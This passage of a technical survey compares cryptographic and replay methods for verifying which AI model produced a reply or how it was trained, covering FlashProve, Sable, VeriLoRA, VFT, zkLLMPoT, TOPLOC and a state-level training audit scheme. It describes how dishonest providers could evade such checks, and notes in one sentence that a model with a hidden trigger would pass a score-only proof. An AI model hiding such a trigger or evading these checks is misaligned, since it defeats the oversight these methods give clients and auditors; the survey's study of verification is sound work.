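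Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM was in its largest published test. Some of the speedup comes from Sable's newer GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores, and zkLLM does the additional work of hiding the weights.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. The provider proves only the work of those eight, which saves time. It also proves that the model selected them, so it can't swap one expert for another, a form of cheating that Song's error limits often missed.

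Most of the verification time comes from slow Python code. Solberg expects a fully compiled verifier to take a few seconds.

### Secret weights and smaller proofs

Each proof reveals the values at 153 random positions in every encoded list of weights. The encoding doubles each list's length, so any half of the encoded values determines the whole list. A client who collected about 19,000 proofs could therefore reconstruct every weight. The proofs also reveal intermediate values computed from the prompts. If a provider put several customers' requests in one proof, those customers could learn about each other's prompts.

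The proofs are also too large to send with every reply. The Ethereum Foundation wants proofs from the systems it uses to be no larger than 300 kilobytes by the end of 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is about 470 times that size. Solberg recommends the current version for auditors, who can download and check a file that large.

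Recursive compression would make the proofs smaller. The provider would check the large proof and send the client a short proof that the check succeeded. This second proof has to cover everything the verifier does, and much of that is hashing. Solberg reduced the verifier's hashing from 17.8 million steps to 4.2 million and wrote the equations needed to prove each step. At the measured speed, proving all 4.2 million would take about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the time the main proof takes.

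The recursive system still lacks equations for the verifier's other arithmetic, software that records a run of the verifier in a form the provider can prove, and outer layers that add zero knowledge. Until someone builds these parts, nobody can measure how small or fast a compressed Sable proof would be, and a provider with secret weights needs another system, such as Anthropic's FlashProve.

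## FlashProve, a proof that keeps the weights secret

A company whose weights are a trade secret can't use Sable, because anyone who collected enough proofs could reconstruct the model. Such a company could use FlashProve, a proof system whose proofs, unlike Sable's, are zero knowledge, so they don't reveal the weights. Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026, with co-authors from EPFL, MIT and the blockchain companies StarkWare and Succinct.

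The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* says that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of this kind. It adds that developers have their own reason to want one, because it would help them notice if an insider tampered with a model in use.

When the weights are secret, clients normally have to trust the developer about which model a commitment contains. An outside evaluator can partly fix this. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that evaluators currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves. With FlashProve, an evaluator could collect proofs during its tests and publish the results with the commitment. A client whose own proofs match that commitment would then know that the results apply to the model it is using, even though neither the client nor the evaluator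 has seen the weights.

Nobody offers this as a service yet. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling the work "intermediate progress". *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

### Committing to weights that nobody else can see

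Like Sable, FlashProve replaces the model with an integer version, encodes the numbers with a Reed–Solomon code and commits to them with Merkle trees. This design should resist attacks by quantum computers. FlashProve works modulo a 64-bit prime, so the model's sums can grow much larger before they wrap around than they can with Sable's 31-bit prime.

The commitment has to hide the weights even though every proof reveals some of the encoded values. The standard way is to mix random numbers into the list of weights before encoding it. Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the provider appends the random number 40. The list 3, 40 becomes the polynomial 3 + 40X, and the provider commits to its values at X = 1, 2, 3 and so on, working modulo 97. The value at 1 is 43. A client who sees only this value learns nothing about the weight, because every weight from 0 to 96 would give 43 with some random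 number. But the value at 2 is 83, and a client who saw both values could subtract them to get 40, then work out that the weight is 3.

Each random number lets the provider safely open one value, so a hiding commitment of this kind allows only a limited number of safe openings, and each proof uses some of them up. This is probably why one FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests, the limit Solberg reports. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, compared with 688,127 if the provider proved each request separately.

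One GPU would need almost five years to reach the limit, but a thousand GPUs would reach it in less than two days. The provider would then have to make a new commitment. This takes only about 39 minutes, but the new commitment contains new random numbers, so nobody can tell from it whether the weights are the same as before. The provider would need to prove that they are, or the evaluator would have to test the model again.

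Sable has neither problem, because its commitment is a plain Merkle root that serves any number of proofs.

### Proving replies in batches

The provider first answers the client as usual and stores the text. Later it proves a single pass over a whole batch of stored texts. Each text, which Anthropic calls a request, can have at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, using a public version with 4-bit weights. The prover ran on one NVIDIA H100 GPU and 24 processor cores. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives the speeds for three batch sizes, from which the times in the last two columns follow:

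| Texts in the batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s | 9.2 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

In the middle row, a batch of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each has 24,576 tokens, which take about 221 seconds at 111.23 tokens per second. The measured times were between 221 and 226 seconds, so a client gets its proof almost four minutes after its batch starts. In the worst case, the GPU has just started another batch when the request arrives, and the client waits more than seven minutes in total. This assumes there are enough requests to fill the next batch.

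Increasing the batch from 1 text to 24 adds 162 seconds, or about 7 seconds per extra text. The remaining 52 seconds or so seem to be a fixed overhead for each batch, regardless of its size. Going beyond 24 texts improves efficiency only slightly. A batch of 64 is 11% more efficient than a batch of 24 but takes more than twice as long, and according to Anthropic's performance guide, it is unreliable on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

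Much of the fixed work probably comes from handling the weights. They take up 232 gigabytes, nearly three times what the GPU can hold, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). The provider, which needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory, keeps the weights there and sends them to the GPU one segment at a time. The GPU does the calculations and encoding for each segment before the next one replaces it. A larger batch spreads this work over more texts.

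### Paying only for the experts a token uses

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model with 400.7 billion parameters, according to Solberg, and each token uses 16.15 billion of them, or about 4%. As with Sable, the provider has to prove only the work of the experts each token uses. For a dense model of the same size, in which every token uses every weight, the provider would have to prove about 25 times as much work. At the same speed per weight used, FlashProve would prove only four or five tokens a second.

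The saving applies to the calculations but not to storage. The commitment has to cover every expert, because the provider can't know in advance which ones future prompts will use. A batch of 24,576 tokens is also likely to use nearly all of Maverick's 128 experts, so nearly all the weights have to pass through the GPU each time.

Sable's results suggest that a mixture of experts isn't always much faster to prove than a dense model of similar size. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, but its proofs took almost as long as those of the dense Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg calculates that FlashProve needs 6 to 11 times less time per weight used on Maverick than Sable does on Qwen3-30B-A3B. FlashProve's large batches may explain part of this difference, because they spread the work for the weights over 24,576 tokens, compared with 4,096 in Sable's single sequence.

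### One token, or all of them less strictly

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token. It shows that the token the provider claims is the integer model's most likely next token, given the whole window of text. The other tokens in the window are the input, and the proof doesn't show where they came from.

The speed of 110 tokens a second therefore counts tokens processed, not tokens proved. At the default setting, a batch of 24 windows proves 24 tokens in 221 seconds, or one every nine seconds. Proving a 500-token reply this way would take 500 windows and about 77 minutes of GPU time.

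A client could use the default setting for spot checks if it chose which position to check only after receiving the reply. But even an honest provider would fail some of these checks if it served the ordinary 16-bit model. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the integer model's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If a dishonest provider's substitute model differed at 20% of positions, the client would expect it to fail about ten of fifty checks, and an honest provider to fail three to five. The client would need many checks to tell the two apart.

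FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. Each token must pass a looser test than being the most likely one. Some looseness is unavoidable if the provider serves replies with ordinary floating-point software, since at the rates above a 500-token reply would contain 34 to 47 mismatches. But the looseness also gives a dishonest provider some choice over the wording, as TAO's limits do where two tokens are nearly tied.

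Neither setting checks the random draws that chatbots normally use to pick tokens. Solberg also points out that FlashProve accepts a reply as valid even if the provider has cut it short. FlashProve's looser check may well be enough for a customer who suspects that a routing service has swapped in a much smaller model. It is less suitable where the exact wording matters, for example if a reply settles a bet.

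The proof also concerns the 4-bit model, so a client who paid for Maverick at 16 bits would need a separate reason to believe the 4-bit version is close enough.

### What the proofs cost

Anthropic's baseline was vLLM running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Proving a batch took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving it. At the heaviest load tested, where vLLM uses its GPUs most efficiently, it took about 94 times as much.

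A fair objection to judging FlashProve by its overhead is that the ratio is higher for a company with faster serving software. The rise from 72 to 94 already shows this effect. Given the prover's speed, an overhead of 72 implies that vLLM handled about 8,000 tokens a second on each GPU, and 94 implies about 10,500. If a provider had tuned its own software to handle 20,000, proofs would take about 180 times as long as serving.

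However, better serving software wouldn't make the proof itself more expensive. The proof would still take 9.2 seconds of GPU time per text, or about 0.64 cents at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price Solberg assumed for Sable. Clients who want proof of an important answer will probably care more about the proof's price than about the ratio. The ratio should also be lower for requests where most of the tokens are in the reply, because writing a token takes more GPU time than reading one. Still, few companies could afford to prove all their traffic, and a provider would more likely prove a random sample of requests.

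Constantin reports that the only previous proof of the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast in full batches and about 900 times as fast for a single text.

Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, and the client also downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, so a client gains little from using more threads. These sizes and times are practical for an auditor or a careful customer, but a chatbot user would have to download thousands of times as much data as the text itself.

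Companies with secret weights can instead use trusted hardware, which avoids the computation needed for a proof but requires the client to trust the hardware. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a design that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published in June 2025. In that design, a security chip measures each stage of a server's start-up, and a separate server releases the keys only if the measurements match the expected ones.

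### What Lean has checked

Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped build FlashProve. 杨 reports that Claude did most of the work, including writing a 114-page paper on the protocol. Constantin explains that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team also wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean files make up 95.2% of the published repository.

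Lean checks every step of the proofs, so a reviewer has to understand only the definitions and the statements of the theorems. FlashProve's three main theorems cover completeness (an honest provider's proof passes), soundness and zero knowledge.

These theorems are about the protocol, a mathematical description of what the provider and client do, not about the programs that implement it. Pogorelec describes three programs. The first is a verifier written in Lean, with a formal proof, checked by Lean, that it accepts only claims the soundness theorem covers. It is slow, so clients would normally use the second, a faster verifier written in C++. The C++ verifier has no formal proof, but it agreed with the Lean one on every test proof. The third program, the prover, has been checked only by ordinary tests and reviews.

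An error in the prover can't make a false claim pass, because soundness depends only on the verifier. But the secrecy of the weights, the provider's main reason for choosing FlashProve over Sable, depends on the prover, which is the program with the least formal assurance. If the prover used the same random numbers twice or failed to add them, its proofs could still pass while revealing the weights. The client would have no reason to complain, and the provider might never notice.

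A client can protect itself more easily by using the C++ verifier for everyday checks and the Lean verifier when a lot depends on the answer.

Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to compare them by hand, with help from a visual tool in the repository. The comparison matters because if the theorem's statement left out the link between the weights and the reply, Lean would still accept a correct proof of it. The system would then have the same gap that Xia and colleagues found in their copy of zkLLM, where proofs passed even after they had changed the weights.

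Designers of other proof systems have also turned to Lean. Lean's *ArkLib*, which introduces a library for such proofs, argues that SNARKs are ideal for formal verification because their security arguments are long and intricate, and one mistake can let an attacker prove something false. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs. VEIL's security rested on about 30 pages of delicate mathematics that no outside expert had reviewed, and Succinct considered that too much to release unchecked.

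But verifying part of a system doesn't verify the whole. In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced a joint effort to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that this work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, and also discusses a bug in it. FlashProve's theorems cover the entire protocol, which is more than most proof systems can offer, but the same caution applies to its C++ code and its prover.

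### FlashProve, Sable and Attestable

The table compares the published tests of FlashProve and Sable. The costs assume $2.50 per GPU-hour for both, although Sable ran on a different GPU, the RTX PRO 6000.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion used per token | About 32 billion parameters, all used |
| What one proof covers | One likeliest token, or every token under a looser test | Every token exactly, with the random draws and the ending |
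| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Weights | Hidden | Leak a little with each proof |
| Uses of one commitment | 688,127 batches | No limit |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Verification on one core | 21 s | 19 to 56 s |
| Cost per 1,024 tokens | 0.64 cents | 1.6 cents (Qwen2.5-32B) |
| Main memory | About 290 GB | At most 188 GB |
| Machine-checked security proof | Yes, for the protocol | No |

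FlashProve takes less GPU time per token than Sable because Maverick uses half as many weights per token as Qwen2.5-32B. For each billion weights used, FlashProve takes about 0.57 seconds of GPU time per 1,024 tokens and Sable about 0.7. The hardware and text lengths differ, so this small gap doesn't show that FlashProve's design is faster. The similar speeds do suggest that zero knowledge adds little to the proving time, as Sun and colleagues found with zkLLM. For the provider, the main drawbacks of secrecy are the limit on each commitment and the fact that outsiders can't recompute it.

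For an open-weight model, Sable therefore seems the better choice if the client needs the exact reply or a long context and can handle the large proofs. Only FlashProve, of the two, works when the weights are secret.

Attestable, the company whose results Xia and colleagues cite, reached a similar speed with a dense model, Gemma 4. Its August 2026 figure of 53 tokens a second is about 19 seconds per 1,024 tokens, or 0.62 seconds per billion weights, which falls between FlashProve and Sable. Working directly with 8-bit integers could be an advantage, but speed alone isn't enough to rank the three systems. A prover can run faster if it produces larger proofs, has a higher soundness error, or proves less about each reply, as FlashProve's two settings show.

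## Proving and replaying training runs

FlashProve and Sable check each reply by proving a single pass over the finished text, whereas training takes thousands of steps or more, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. If a provider falsifies one early step, it can compute all the later ones correctly and still end up with the wrong model. The state passed between steps is also large. One copy of Llama-3.1-405B's weights takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

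Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle. A company may be willing to publish its weights but not its training data, which can include licensed text or customers' records. A challenger can't re-run the training without that data.

Delay matters less for a training run than for a chatbot's reply, and the provider can shorten it by proving many steps at once. The provider has to run step 499 before step 500, but if it saves the state after each step, separate machines can prove both at the same time.

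### What a proof of one step has to cover

Take a model with a single weight w that predicts w × x. Suppose w = 3, x = 2, the right answer is 10 and the learning rate, which sets how far the weight moves, is 0.1. A training step has three parts:

1. The forward pass computes the prediction, 6, which is 4 too low.
2. The backward pass computes the gradient, which measures how the error changes with the weight. If the error is half the squared difference, the gradient is −4 × 2 = −8.
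3. The update subtracts 0.1 × −8 from the weight, which becomes 3.8.

The proof has to cover all three. If it left out the backward pass, the provider could claim a gradient of 50 and correctly prove that the new weight is −2.

A neural network layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to get Y. If G holds the gradient for each entry of Y, the backward pass computes XᵀG, the gradient for the weights, and GWᵀ, the gradient passed to the previous layer. (The ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.) Both are matrix products, so sum-check works for them as it does for the forward pass. For every matrix product in the forward pass, the provider therefore has to prove about three in total. Lookup tables cover the slopes of functions such as GELU.

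LoRA, the lighter kind of fine-tuning that Arun and colleagues used to test Verde, reduces this work. It freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the thin matrices have a width, or rank, of 8, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The provider no longer has to compute a gradient for W, but it still has to prove that it passed the data forwards through the frozen layers and the gradients back through them.

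In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved LoRA training steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They later renamed their system VeriLoRA. On an A100 GPU, proving one step on one training example took 122 to 249 seconds, and committing to the values took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. They tested adapters on only one matrix per layer and used the simplest update rule, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate. The more common Adam optimizer also needs square roots and divisions.

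Liao and colleagues' formula for passing gradients back through a layer also seems incomplete. A transformer adds each layer's input to its output, and the formula leaves out the gradient that flows along this shortcut. If the code follows the formula, an honest provider would be proving a slightly different procedure from ordinary LoRA.

Xia and colleagues say that proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running the step without a proof. But in their own tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving took 5,000 times as long for 64 tokens and 11,100 times as long for 2,048 tokens. The 2,048-token proof took 253 seconds, which implies that the step alone took only 23 milliseconds. An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and running 2,048 tokens forwards and backwards through 7 billion weights needs about 57 trillion, so the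 step should take at least 0.18 seconds. The run without a proof therefore probably covered only part of the model.

The 253-second proof would take at most about 1,400 times as long as a full training step, which fits the usual figure. The real overhead may be higher, because the proof may also have covered only part of the model. zkLLM took 620 seconds to prove just the forward pass of a model this size on the same number of tokens.

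### Folding the steps into one certificate

VeriLoRA produces a separate proof for each training step. Liao and colleagues measured a checking time of 2.2 seconds per proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a client would need more than six hours to check 10,000 steps. Checking one proof would also take longer than running the step on a good GPU, so a client that had such a GPU and was allowed to see the data would do better to repeat the training.

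Folding combines the proofs for separate training steps into one. Suppose one proof shows that step 1 takes the training state from hash h₀ to hash h₁, and another shows that step 2 takes it from h₁ to h₂. The provider then proves that it has two valid proofs and that the first ends at the hash where the second begins. This new proof shows that training led from h₀ to h₂, so the client no longer needs the first two. The provider can keep combining proofs in pairs until one is left, which takes 14 rounds for 10,000 steps.

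A provider can also extend a single proof one training step at a time. Each new proof covers the latest step and shows that the previous proof was valid. Cryptographers call this incrementally verifiable computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) used it in Kaizen, an early system for proving whole training runs. A Kaizen proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check.

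Producing the proof is much slower. Kaizen took 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, so 10,000 steps would take 102 days. An older system, zkDL, took under a minute per step for a network with 200 million parameters, according to an announcement by IACR (2023), an association of cryptologists. But the announcement describes a proof for each step rather than one for the whole run.

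*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes VFT, a system that combines LoRA with folding. Before training, the provider publishes commitments to the starting weights, the dataset and a list of settings. The proof for each training step then shows that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the committed settings. The provider can choose the batches using a public seed, so that anyone can work out which examples it should have used, or keep the choice secret and prove only that every example belongs to the dataset.

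VFT can also enforce limits on the data, such as a maximum number of medical examples. Each example carries labels for its source, licence and subject, and the proof shows that the totals stay within the limits. But the provider supplies the labels, so an auditor would still need a way to check that examples labelled "general" aren't medical records.

Proving one step reportedly took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. At rank 8, proving all 10,000 steps of the run would take about two days. Folding the 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and checking the final 4.1-megabyte proof took under 0.2 seconds.

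These figures are hard to trust. Xia and colleagues list the model used in VFT's proofs as not reported. Akgül and colleagues describe batches of 64 examples padded to 2,048 tokens, which would mean proving about 7,800 tokens a second. That is more than 60 times FlashProve's best speed, and FlashProve proves only forward passes. The step counts are also inconsistent. A dataset of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps per pass, but the results treat 10,000 steps as one pass. VFT usefully describes what a training certificate should contain, but it isn't good evidence that anyone can produce one this quickly for a large model.

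### Proving the result instead of the training

A client may care more about how well a model works than about how the provider trained it. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove only that a finished model reaches a certain score. Although they call this a proof of training, it covers just a forward pass, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

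The order of events matters in this design:

1. An auditor chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The provider commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The provider runs the model on them and proves the score in zero knowledge.

If the provider saw the texts before committing, it could train the model on them and get a misleadingly good score. The usual score is the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical papers reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could set the limit between those values to test whether a model had improved on biomedical text. Other scores could measure differences between groups of people or how often the model refuses harmful requests.

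For 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another 138 to 206 seconds, but the provider does this only once per model. The auditor can check a proof in less than half a second.

Liang and colleagues estimated these times by timing separate operations on made-up numbers and adding up the results, so a complete proof could take longer. The 512-token test is also small. At the same speed, proving a 100,000-token test of the 13-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours, which is acceptable for a model that people will use for months.

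zkLLMPoT and Kaizen prove different things, although Liang and colleagues compare the two systems' times and conclude that theirs is more efficient. A zkLLMPoT proof doesn't show which data the provider used, which optimizer it ran or how many steps it took. A provider could produce a valid proof without training anything, by copying someone else's model that scored well enough. A model with a hidden trigger would also pass, because the trigger has no effect on texts that don't contain it. The proof suits a client who is paying for a measurable improvement, but it can't show where a model came from.

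### Replaying a run on a different GPU

A client that owns the training data can share it with a second company and have that company repeat the run. In an earlier approach called proof of learning, the provider saves the model's weights at intervals, and a checker repeats some of the training and accepts results that match within a tolerance for rounding differences. Researchers found ways to forge these records by exploiting that tolerance.

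Those differences are large enough to change a model. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image classifier on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and data order. The three trained models had accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%. In 2024, they published a way to remove the differences, before Arun and colleagues did so for Verde by fixing the order of additions.

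The method lets each machine add in its own order. If the client wants a 32-bit model, both companies compute in 64 bits and round to 32 after each operation. Errors from the order of addition appear in the last bits of the 64-bit result, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails to make the two results match when they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In a simplified example, suppose the machines round to whole numbers and their results differ by at most 0.1. The provider gets 4.52 and rounds it to 5, while the challenger gets 4.47 and rounds it to 4. To prevent this, the provider records that it rounded up, and the challenger rounds up too.

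But copying every decision would cause new errors. If the provider gets 4.98, it rounds up to 5. A challenger who got 5.03 and also rounded up would end up with 6. The provider therefore records a direction only when its result is more than a quarter of the way from the nearest whole number:

| Provider's result | Log entry | Challenger's result | Challenger's action | Both get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
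| 4.52 | Up | 4.47 | Rounds up | 5 |
| 4.47 | Down | 4.52 | Rounds down | 4 |
| 4.98 | None | 5.03 | Rounds to nearest | 5 |

Srivastava and colleagues used this method to train ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and to fine-tune GPT-2. In each case, the 32-bit weights were identical on all three GPUs.

Once honest runs match exactly, the two companies can store hashes of their checkpoints in Merkle trees and bisect to find the first interval where they differ. The referee then reruns the training in that interval, which may be as long as a whole pass through the data. Verde narrows the search to a single operation, so its referee needs far less computing power.

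As with Verde, the client has to pay for a second run. Computing in 64 bits adds to the cost because it uses twice as much memory as 32 bits and is many times slower on many GPUs. For companies that train at 16 bits, the method could use 32-bit arithmetic instead, which would add less to the cost.

The provider also has to store the log. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte. A GPT-2 operation that outputs 768 numbers for each of 1,024 tokens would add about 157 kilobytes, and a training step has many operations. To save space, Srivastava and colleagues adjust the threshold so that the provider records fewer directions. They estimate that proof of learning would need more than 140 times as much storage if it compared the weights at every step.

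The log gives a dishonest provider a small opportunity to cheat. If the provider's result were 4.3, it could record "up", and a challenger who followed the log would get 5 instead of 4. The challenger can prevent most of this by rejecting any entry that ordinary rounding differences couldn't explain. In this example, the challenger would reject "up" because 4.3 is too far from 4.5 for an honest provider's machine to have rounded it up.

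### Checking frontier training under an agreement between states

Replaying a run is less practical when the provider is a leading AI company and the client is a foreign government. The company won't hand over its data and weights, and few others could afford to repeat the run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a scheme for this case.

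The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk but relies on developers to report their own totals. Agreements between states usually need stronger evidence than self-reporting. International inspectors check nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Biological Weapons Convention has had no verification system since it came into force in 1975.

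The proposed scheme records the whole run with little overhead and proves only a sample of it. Xia and colleagues call this general approach "commit first, prove later" and describe a fine-tuning system that already uses it, with trusted hardware in place of proofs. The system slowed training by 11% to 36%, and for a 14-billion-parameter model it needed 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 examples.

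In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the provider first commits to the model's structure, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, its GPUs hash six arrays of numbers per layer at every step. Devices attached to the network also hash the data passing between servers, because otherwise the provider could invent records of a run that never happened.

Once the record is final, an auditor picks steps at random. The provider reloads the saved weights, repeats those steps on its GPUs, and proves in zero knowledge that the values match the recorded hashes and that a random sample of the arithmetic is correct. The proof covers the GPU's actual 16-bit floating-point operations, so the provider wouldn't have to train an integer model.

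Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured two parts of this scheme, and the rest is a plan:

| Part | Measured | Estimated or still to build |
|---|---|---|
| Making training reproducible to the last bit | 1.6% to 8.2% slower (7-billion-parameter Llama on eight H100s) | Fast software for models that split each matrix across several GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 1.6% to 3.3% slower with a test program | 0.5% to 1.5% with a better one |
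| Recording network traffic | – | A reliable way to match the traffic to the model's arrays |
| Proving the sampled steps | – | A proof system with built-in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic |
| Whole system for a 405-billion-parameter model | – | 2% to 10% extra training cost |

The total of 2% to 10% leaves out the computation needed for the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast it with an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of their design, since most of the reduction comes from proving only a small sample and counting those proofs separately.

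The step from eight GPUs to a frontier run is also large, since Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B on 16,384 GPUs. When a model splits its matrices across GPUs, the existing reproducible settings slow communication between them by 64% to 89%, so the single-digit estimate depends on software that nobody has written. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype to take about 36 months. They think special verification chips would take six to ten years.

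Keeping the weights from the latest 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which seems manageable for a cluster of this size. To answer questions about older steps, the provider would have to keep the weights from every step or rerun part of the training from an earlier checkpoint.

Sampling is a more fundamental limitation, because random checks would almost certainly miss a single false step in a long run. In that step, a company could swap in weights it had secretly trained elsewhere. The network devices would record the traffic from the swap, but the auditor would apparently compare traffic with computation only for the steps it checked. A folded proof covering every step would catch the swap, but would require far more computation.

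The first version would also cover only the initial training of dense models in a single data centre. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that both are increasingly important to the most capable systems. It would not record traffic between GPUs in the same server. A state could still train a model in an undeclared data centre, where no auditor had installed devices.

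## Costs, delays and trust compared

Many clients only want to know whether the provider ran a cheaper model than the one they paid for. They can check this with methods that need far less computation than a proof or a second run but give weaker guarantees.

### Sampled paths and fingerprints

Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to the value of every neuron with a Merkle tree. The client then follows a random path through the network:

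1. It picks a random neuron in the last layer. The provider opens that neuron's value, its weights and the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the client recomputes the neuron.
2. It picks one of those earlier neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

Checking unconnected neurons would be less effective than checking a connected path. In tests, different models behaved similarly in their early layers, so a check there would probably pass even if the output was wrong. A path always includes a neuron near the output and ends at the input, which the client knows.

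For Llama-2-7B on an RTX 3090, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds. The client had to download about 3.4 megabytes, which it checked in 12.44 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for the same model on the same machine, about 67,000 times as long as the commitment. Text length may explain some of this gap, because the commitment covered 64 tokens and zkLLM's published tests used 2,048.

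The method seems good at catching a provider who runs a different model. When Anchuri and colleagues compared the basic and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, the values along the paths differed measurably in every test. They also tried to forge values that would fit the committed model, but none of about 3.5 million paths through the forged values came close to passing.

A provider could instead falsify one neuron and compute everything after it correctly. If the layer has 4,096 neurons, a single path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching this, and the client would need about 12,270 paths for a 95% chance. By then it would have downloaded the weights of about 95% of the neurons in that layer, leaving little advantage over running the model itself. Anchuri and colleagues leave this kind of cheating as an open problem for language models. Each path also reveals some of the weights.

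*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that the provider makes while it writes a reply. The provider takes the largest values in the output of the model's last layer and stores them as a polynomial. For example, the values 7 at position 2 and 9 at position 4 both lie on the line 5 + X, so the numbers 5 and 1 are enough to store both points. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the layer's output values for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

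A checker who has the weights runs the model over the finished text in a single pass and compares the largest values from that pass with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding. According to *TOPLOC*, this check caught every change of model, prompt or precision in the tests, raised no false alarms, and worked across different types of GPU.

Those results are less informative about a provider who tries to beat the check. Such a provider could generate the reply with a small model, run the large model once over the finished text, and take the fingerprint from that pass. The fingerprint would be genuine, and the provider would still save money because processing a finished text takes much less GPU time than generating one. The checker can make this harder by also testing whether the large model would have chosen each token, as Karvonen and colleagues do.

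The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems also warns that providers can evade statistical fingerprints. It worked with the company LambdaClass to develop CommitLLM, a protocol for open-weight models. The provider keeps using ordinary GPUs, commits to its work and answers audits afterwards. CommitLLM is meant to fall between fingerprints and full proofs in both overhead and strength.

### Six methods side by side

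In the table, "runs" means multiples of the cost of running the model once.

| | Verde | TAO | Sable | FlashProve | Sampled paths | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | One of the providers | One challenger, and most of the committee if it votes | No one, if users can recompute the commitment | Whoever vouches for the model behind the commitment | No one, but some cheating escapes | The checker |
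| Who needs the weights | Every provider | The provider, challengers and committee | The provider | The provider | The provider; the client sees some | The provider and the checker |
| Provider's extra work † | 0.58 to 2.18 runs, plus a second provider | 0.003 runs | 41 to 50 runs (Qwen2.5-32B) | 72 to 94 runs | 5.8 ms | Making a short fingerprint |
| Client's work † | Comparing hashes; at most one operation | None, unless it is the referee | 19 to 40 s on one core | 21 s on one core | 12 ms | None, unless it is the checker |
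| Time until the result is final † | A second run, plus any dispute | The challenge window | 1.5 to 7 minutes | About 4 minutes per batch | One exchange of messages | One pass over the text |
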